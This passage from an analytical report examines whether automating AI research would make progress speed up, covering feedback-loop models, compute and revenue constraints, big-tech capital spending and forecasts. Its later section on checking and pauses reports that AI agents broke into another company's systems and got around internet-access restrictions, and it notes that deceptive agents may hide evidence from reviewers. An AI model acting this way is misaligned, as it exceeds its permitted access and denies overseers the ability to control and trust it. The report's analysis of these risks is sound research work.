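It is less clear whether a shortage of training data would stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Some of that progress came from filtering the text used for pretraining, which seems to be a one-time gain. Some came from the tasks and examples used in later training, which AI systems could help produce. But a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues suggests that most algorithmic progress lets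 developers get more out of the same data, so a shortage need not become a bottleneck.

Both views are compatible with an acceleration limited to certain skills. AI systems can generate new programming and mathematics problems and check the answers automatically, but for a skill such as nursing, much of the useful data has to come from real patients and people who know what good care looks like. There are hardly any public estimates of how much AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether data is already becoming a bottleneck.

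### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some strong researchers cannot be replaced by any number of weak ones. For example, he notes that no number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Most models of self-sustaining acceleration imply the opposite, because they combine gains from cheaper AI and from more capable AI into one number.

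In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. Benjamin F. Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks.

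Tadepalli shows that neither gain can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. In his model, research output can't exceed what people would produce alone by more than a factor of:

1 / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If α is 80% and σ is zero, research can be at most five times as fast, the same limit as in the formula for speeding up part of a researcher's work. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 62 times. In either case, making AI cheaper to run can't raise the limit.

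If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 2,000 more. Even if AI could do nearly every task, the laboratory would never have more than the equivalent of 3,000 researchers. That fixed workforce would face ever harder problems, so progress would slow.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both of the following:

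λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The exponents λ and β come from the research equation. The left-hand sides are the returns to research for efficiency and for capability, and the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up in the long run.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency (about 2.5 times a year) by the growth of research staff (about 2.4 times a year). The efficiency figure pools four very different estimates. One is based on the fall in the cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and implies a gain of about 3.2 times a year. Another counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale and implies about 1.1 times a year.

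Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond each length. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and another to 8%. After excluding horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

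Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, not to represent anyone's degree of belief. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

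This conclusion seems to conflict with the apple-picking model, in which laboratories have plenty of agents but the agents can't reach the harder improvements. Both could be right, because the agents' limited reach may be the main constraint today, while Tadepalli's calculation concerns which constraint would dominate if recent trends continued for a long time.

But his estimate of capability may also be too high, because a research task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. For example, people can decide quickly which large model to train next, but AI systems did not yet make such decisions in late 2026. If people keep doing these short but difficult tasks, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests, and capability could become the tighter limit.

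The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task. It assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. Tadepalli's condition applies only to the long run, so failing it doesn't rule out a temporary acceleration.

### How fast and how far after full automation

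Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold. They also assume that compute stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods, and that nobody pauses the work to study the systems or check that they are safe.

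The results depend mainly on three parameters.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Image-recognition data, with five adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with how efficiently people learn |

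A fourth parameter, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, measures how strongly the pace of research responds to more AI researchers working in parallel. It affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Each simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. With the other parameters at their medians, the second takes about 3% less time than the first. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero when software can't improve any further. Progress speeds up while r is above one and slows once it falls below one.

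They ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years' worth did. About 40% of runs fitted three years of progress into four months, and about 10% fitted ten years into the same period. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

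### Which assumptions matter most

The initial speed-up matters most for the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress. With compute fixed, making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. Their range for the initial speed-up implies about a 60% chance that it exceeds 6 and a 17% chance that it exceeds 20. The full simulation gives almost the same probabilities, so runs in which progress later accelerated must have roughly offset those in which it slowed.

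Acceleration after the initial speed-up matters more for the shortest bursts. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast on average. The initial speed-up exceeds 18 only about 21% of the time, but about 40% of runs reached this pace.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is weak. Five AI researchers estimated the overall effect of such a workforce at 2 to 20 times, with an average that implies about 10 times for software. Estimating each source of improvement separately gave an average equivalent to 28 times. The simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements by then.

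Their median for r also depends on a judgement about capability. They start with 1.4 for image recognition and then double it, because they think a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Without this adjustment, and with their others unchanged, the median would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2. A typical run would then start with a large jump in speed and slow down afterwards. Tadepalli's objection to treating better researchers as equivalent to more of them therefore matters a great deal.

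Room for improvement is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning uses about 10^24 calculations, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28. That leaves a 10,000-fold gap, which they widen to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold. They add a further gain of 10,000-fold to ten-billion-fold, because AI could learn from much more and better data than a person encounters, and because evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. They acknowledge that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

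### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI systems will have used up many of the easy gains before they can do all the research. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a version of their model in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The probability of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%. But since this version starts earlier, they also raised the median r to 1.7 and added three years of room for improvement, so the result is only a partial answer to the objection.

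They also tested whether the time needed to train new models would slow progress. In this version, the laboratory uses some of its efficiency gains to halve the length of its training runs each time the pace of progress doubles. The results barely changed. But the test assumes that shorter runs work just as well, which may not hold for methods that need a very large run to be useful.

Compute for experiments is a more serious constraint. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at one, but the evidence doesn't rule out a lower value, which would put a ceiling on the speed of progress. However, they also assume that compute stops growing, which probably understates the pace of AI progress as a whole.

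They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. They concede that this may be too optimistic if companies have to use a lot of compute to produce good data. If broad capability lags, three years of progress in software might bring much less than three years of progress in fields such as medicine.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical. They doubt, by Davidson and Houlden's account, that an explosion driven by software alone would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Better algorithms and more compute have together recently raised effective compute about tenfold a year, so on their view such an explosion would end after the equivalent of roughly one year of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden expect room for at least six years' worth of progress.

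## Loops through revenue, chips and the wider economy

Davidson and Houlden's simulation kept the stock of chips fixed, but AI progress helps pay for more chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which companies spend on compute and data for the next models. AI systems can also help engineers design faster chips. These loops are slower than the one through software, but they could supply more compute if a software acceleration runs short of it.

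Chips are treated here as part of the feedback loop rather than as an outside input, because revenue from AI progress pays for them. The main question is whether progress would still speed up if the loop had to fund its own growth.

### The steps and their delays

| Loop | Steps | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Better AI does more research, which produces better algorithms and then better AI | Days for a better research tool, months for a new leading model |
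| Revenue and compute | Better AI earns more, and the money buys compute for training and research | Weeks if a company can rent existing chips, one to three years if it needs a new data centre |
| Data | More users and more money provide better examples for later training | Weeks to months |
| Chip design | AI helps engineers design faster chips, which then run AI | Two to four years |
| Chip production | AI and its profits help build more chip factories | Three to five years |
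| Wider economy | AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra income in more AI | Several years or more |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the software loop first, because it requires only training new models, and chip production last, because it requires new factories. TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got its first large data centre running in 122 days by using an empty factory and portable gas turbines.

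AI's contribution to hardware has been modest so far. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. It also found a better way to schedule jobs across Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing power. The scheduling gain arrived sooner than the chip improvement because it needed no new hardware.

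One of these loops can run without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better model can earn money that buys more training compute, which makes the next model better. If compute spending rises in proportion to revenue and chip prices don't change, their formula implies that this loop accelerates by itself once each additional ECI point raises revenue by about 15%.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, the best models gained about nine ECI points in that time, so revenue rose by about 14% per point. That is close to the threshold, but AI companies' revenue has more typically tripled each year, which is only about 8% per point. Both figures probably overstate how much better models raise revenue, because many customers were just starting to use AI and would have spent more even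 if the models had stopped improving.

### Why two weak loops can accelerate together

Suppose the amount of AI research labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip speed. Suppose also that r is 0.6 for both, so doubling the research on either makes it about 1.52 times as good.

If only software improves, doubling AI labour makes software 1.52 times as efficient, which raises AI labour by the same factor. The next two rounds multiply AI labour by 1.29 and 1.16, so the loop fades. If AI also does the chip research, the first doubling makes software and chips each 1.52 times as good. Together they multiply AI labour by 2.3, more than the initial doubling, and the next two rounds multiply it by 2.7 and 3.3. The combined loop accelerates, though neither loop could alone, because the two values of r add up to more than one.

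The slower loop still limits the pace. If a new generation of chips is twice as fast, and software research runs its course before the next generation arrives, AI labour rises 5.7-fold in total. The additional research then makes the next generation 2.8 times as fast as this one. Each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, but the laboratory has to wait for chipmakers to design and produce the chips.

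Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. By these odds, the slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration. The odds are judgements, though the figure for chip technology fits the high r that researchers have estimated for computer hardware.

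Loops at different companies can also reinforce each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which companies that share improvements can accelerate as a group even if none of them could alone. Once research in the model is very productive, the length of the development cycle becomes the main limit on speed.

### A model of the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In the paper's model, better technology in one research sector can make research in the others more productive. Higher output also finances more research and compute.

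Investment alone normally can't make growth accelerate, because most work needs people. If 60% of income goes to workers and 40% to the owners of machines and buildings, 10% more machines and buildings would raise output by only about 4%. AI changes this by letting companies expand labour through investment too. If AI could do all the work, 10% more machines and AI systems would raise output by 10%, and better technology would add to that.

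Growth becomes "explosive" in the model when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether they do depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each sector, and how many of each sector's tasks AI does.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by the same economists, estimates that long-run growth would double if AI did 8% of tasks in every sector and become explosive at 13%. Returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware research than elsewhere, so automating a task there contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services.

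They also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite.

The result depends most on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. The model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough. Nobody knows how fast that will happen, so I would treat the six years as an illustration rather than a forecast.

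At the 13% threshold, the loops would be only just strong enough to make output explode, and the explosion might take many decades. To reach the threshold, AI also has to perform these tasks in place of workers, which is a stricter requirement than helping with them.

### Who pays for the chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money went on chips and data centres. AI customers paid for only part of the investment, and the rest came from investors and from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping.

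The older businesses can no longer cover the growth in spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion in cash from operations, the Turkish site Hisse.net reported in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over after investment.

By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were together spending $45.2 billion more than they took in, and only Microsoft still had money left. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times* for these figures, adds that Meta planned to issue $95 billion in securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These chipmakers would be helping to finance demand for their own products.

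LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the same four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. AI laboratories depend even more on outside money. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of the laboratories' spending based on expectations.

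Investors can make the loop faster and stronger. Suppose a laboratory earns $20 billion a year and spends all of it on compute. If a better model raises its revenue by 10%, the laboratory can buy 10% more compute. If the same model persuades investors to contribute another $20 billion, the laboratory can buy twice as much compute, perhaps years before customers would have paid for it. But investors can also stop paying while the models are still improving.

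There were signs of doubt in the autumn of 2026, when the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet fell furthest. Its managers acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in AI if it does not produce revenue.

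Useful AI doesn't automatically earn its developer much money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. Cheap open models could preserve that gap by holding down prices. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

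### Chips, buildings and power

More money buys more chips only if manufacturers can make them. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. The company kept about three quarters of its total revenue after paying the direct cost of its products. When supply is tight, some additional spending therefore raises Nvidia's profits instead of the number of chips.

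Nvidia also has to book its supplies far in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, most recently because of multi-year memory contracts. A laboratory that suddenly wanted twice as many chips would probably have to outbid other buyers. Once the chips arrive, installing them is quick. Nvidia says its largest customers got its newest systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

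That is only possible if a building with enough electricity is ready. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity, so money was not the limit in this case. New power plants can take much longer to complete than data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier. On-site gas turbines avoid that wait, but manufacturers can make only a limited number each year.

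Local opposition is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, about 12% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Opposition had therefore not stopped the expansion, though it could matter more as sites become harder to find.

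Adding chips may also increase usable computing power less than proportionally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that thousands of chips working together can lose much of their computing power while waiting for data from memory or from each other.

### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

Spending on compute can't grow faster than the economy forever. The four companies planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of American output. If this spending grew by 60% a year and the economy by 5%, it would reach a fifth of output in about five years, roughly the share the United States now invests in everything from houses to factories. It would exceed the country's output in about nine years and the world's in about twelve.

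Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the model of explosive growth, is preparing a paper on the same problem. Explosive growth is compatible with a GDP limit, because the limit depends on how much AI raises economic growth.

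If AI made the economy grow much faster, spending on compute could keep growing without taking up an ever larger share of output. AI companies could also earn more by doing work that employers now pay people to do. American employees earn roughly $16 trillion a year, so if AI did a fifth of their work for half the price, it would bring in $1.6 trillion a year. That could support far more investment than in 2026. But it would be a one-time increase in AI's share of the economy, so investment growth would eventually have to slow unless the economy grew faster.

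There is little sign of faster economic growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

If the executives are right, growth in compute spending will have to slow within several years. The loops through new chip designs and factories take two to five years per round, so they might complete only one or two rounds before then.

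## When automation keeps progress steady instead of speeding it up

AI companies have kept up their pace of progress by multiplying their researchers and chips every year, which they can't do indefinitely. AI labour may only make up for the slower growth in those inputs. Companies could then automate most of their research without their models improving any faster than before.

### If research effort stopped growing

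Suppose λ and β in the research equation are both one, so a given amount of research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Suppose also that efficiency has been tripling each year because effort has been tripling. If effort then stops growing, efficiency keeps rising each year by about 1.1 times the level it had when effort stopped growing.

The table shows what follows, with every figure as a multiple of its starting level.

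| Years | Efficiency if effort stays fixed | Efficiency at the old pace | Effort needed for the old pace | Effort needed for twice the old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 27 | 27 | 1,458 |

If the human contribution stays fixed, AI systems have to supply twice as much effort as people after one year, 8 times as much after two and 26 times as much after three, just to restore the old pace. Doubling the growth rate takes far more effort, because efficiency then rises ninefold a year and the remaining ideas get harder to find sooner.

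These figures are for all research effort combined. If the supply of chips for experiments also stops growing, AI labour has to make up for that too. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an elasticity of 0.55, labour would have to grow 7.4-fold a year to keep the old pace, or about 54-fold over two years.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicted that the effective workforces of leading laboratories would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Growth from 5,000 to 200,000, for example, would be 40-fold. Keeping progress steady over two years would take only ninefold growth if experimental compute keeps tripling, but 54-fold growth if compute stops growing.

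AI labour can also grow in proportion to efficiency. If it does, and r is one, as it is here, full automation would keep efficiency tripling every year. If AI systems supplied only half the effort at the start, and a fixed human staff supplied the rest, efficiency would reach 2.5, 5 and 9.4 times its starting level after one, two and three years. Growth would eventually settle at about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than before, even though the feedback loop would be making a large difference.

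### Constant growth with continuing automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) shows that automation can continue indefinitely without making growth accelerate. The paper sets out to explain why growth rates were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over human tasks for at least 200 years.

Aghion and colleagues' explanation builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". When some industries become productive much faster than others, their products get cheap and the slow industries take up a growing share of the economy. Work that is essential but hard to improve then limits growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People end up doing almost none of them but still earn about two thirds of all income, and the economy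 grows at a steady rate.

The same reasoning applies to research if plenty of work on one task can't easily make up for too little on another. Each time AI takes over a task, the researchers who did it can move to the tasks that are left. In the report's notation, and with λ at one, the long-run result is:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of C + growth rate of the number of researchers) / β

C is the factor by which automation multiplies each researcher's contribution. Automation can sustain progress here even if the number of researchers stays constant, whereas in Jones's 1995 equation only growth in that number could.

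Suppose 100 researchers work on 100 equally important tasks, which research needs in fixed proportions. Each year AI automates two thirds of the tasks that people still do. People are left with about 33 tasks after one year, 11 after two and 4 after three, so the number of researchers per task rises from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. If β is one, efficiency triples each year, just as it did when the staff tripled each year. Progress stays steady over the three years, even though AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing 96% of them.

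If AI then stopped taking over new tasks, progress would slow, because a single round of automation raises the level of research output without permanently raising its growth rate. The result also requires enough AI labour for the automated tasks, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might not have.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how growth could become explosive. This could happen if AI took over the last task, because people would no longer limit research, or earlier if tasks substituted for each other more easily. They also assume a steady pace of automation, but better AI might take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. Their model therefore shows that rapid automation and steady progress are compatible, but not how likely the combination is.

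Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave some evidence that a few hard tasks still mattered a great deal in late 2026. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### If compute grows more slowly

Compute could be the first input to slow down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* considers an extreme case in which new algorithms depend only on experimental compute. In that case, training compute improves models directly, and experimental compute improves them through better algorithms. If both grow together, METR's time horizon grows in proportion to them, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

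Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied this to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years because more of the improvement happens after compute growth slows. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

They tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. As the theory predicts, the time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This is evidence about how capability responds to compute, but it doesn't support the assumption that researchers don't matter. That assumption rules out from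 the start any chance that AI labour could make up for missing chips.

An appendix adds labour to the model. Suppose labour and compute have both been tripling each year, λ and β both equal one, and compute growth then slows to 1.7-fold a year. With Greenblatt's elasticities, labour would have to grow about 13-fold a year to keep capability growing at its old rate. The extra labour is needed both to replace the missing experiments and to find better algorithms that make up for smaller training runs.

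### Capability trends since 2024

Automation grew rapidly in 2026 by the laboratories' own measures, but the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at close to the 14 points a year it had averaged since late 2024.

Progress had sped up before that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed that acceleration to reasoning models. An effect of automation would therefore have to appear as a further acceleration.

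The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He pointed out that, without help, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about three hours at the same reliability. Naam acknowledged that the two sets of tasks differ, but thought that this didn't fully explain the gap.

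According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November summary of the debate, Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, and that further progress would require exponentially more money and compute because of diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of AI progress had become more expensive, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

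Naam's figures are good evidence that OpenAI was far from full automation, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because an agent that often needs help can still save a researcher a lot of time. OpenAI later reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled between March and October, so the flat results up to July may not have lasted. Naam also estimates that the loop is much further from the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply. Those figures put it within a factor of 1.7.

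One reply to Naam is that public data lag behind what laboratories have already achieved. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included when it found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. But METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

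Another reply is that the index would barely register a moderate effect. Suppose AI gradually doubles researchers' productivity over a year, while staff and compute grow as before. With λ and β at one and Greenblatt's elasticity for labour, efficiency rises 3.5-fold that year instead of threefold. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, the difference is only about one point. If productivity then stays at twice its old level, the total gain never exceeds about 2.5 points. The index could also miss some gains completely, such as software that makes finished models cheaper to run without making them more capable.

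### Why a steady trend is hard to interpret

Steady progress can mean that AI contributed nothing or that it offset a slowdown. For example, two laboratories could each triple their research effort in a year. The first does so entirely with more people and chips, while the second gets only a 1.5-fold increase from them and doubles that with AI. Their models improve at the same rate, but the second laboratory would slow down sharply if it lost its AI systems.

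We therefore need to know what happened to the other inputs, staff and compute. In 2026 the laboratories were still expanding both very quickly, with little slowdown, so AI could hardly have been making up for a shortfall in either. If AI made a large contribution while the trend stayed the same, research must have become harder in some other way.

For example, the gains from reasoning models and from training AI to act as agents may have started to run out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, warned that agent training might have provided a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which the time horizon would grow more slowly. Without evidence that these gains ran out, the simplest reading of the public trend is that AI still contributed only modestly to the best released models.

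An industry-wide trend can also speed up even when no individual company has. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. An index of the best models could likewise speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

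### Checking, unreliable agents and pauses

The more research AI systems do, the more work people have to check. In the example at the start of this section, AI supplies 26 times as much effort as people after three years at the old pace. If checking work takes a person 5% of the time it would take to do it, checking everything would require 1.3 times the existing staff. At 1%, it would occupy about a quarter of them. Doubling the growth rate would require so much more AI labour that checking it would take more than 14 times the staff, even at 1%. Human review is therefore a much greater obstacle to speeding up progress than to maintaining the old pace.

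AI systems' work will need checking as long as they make mistakes that matter, but companies can choose how much of the checking people do. They can have people check only a sample of the work, or let other AI systems review it, as the software company that He and colleagues studied increasingly did. AI review saves less work if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents they check. Deceptive agents are a harder problem, because they may hide the evidence that a reviewer needs. A company can't remove this problem just by choosing to, though better training or monitoring might solve it.

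AI companies sometimes choose to pause their work. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. This pause covered training, testing and running its most capable models with tools.

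Such pauses have been too short to affect the trend much. If the best models gain 15 ECI points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would reduce that year's gain by about 0.6 points. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only weeks after its broader pause. But if incidents become more common as companies run more agents, pauses could regularly slow automated research.

Companies can also decide in advance to take precautions when research speeds up. 80,000 Hours describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. This works only if Anthropic notices the acceleration in time. METR (2026) objected that the argument in the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility of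 substantial acceleration before full automation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later concluded that the August report also understated how much progress was accelerating.

A voluntary slowdown at one company has little effect on the field if its rivals carry on. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

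## Forecasts, and the signs that would confirm or refute them

Several prominent forecasts about automated AI research point to 2028, but some concern AI that can replace a laboratory's programmers, while others concern AI that can do all of the laboratory's research. Few include a prediction of whether AI progress would speed up.

### What the forecasters predict

Automated coding is the easiest milestone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

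Clark makes a stronger prediction in *Import AI 455*. He sees a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. He bases this on public benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing published research, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. A computer can check the answers on both tests, so they support his forecast better for engineering than for research.

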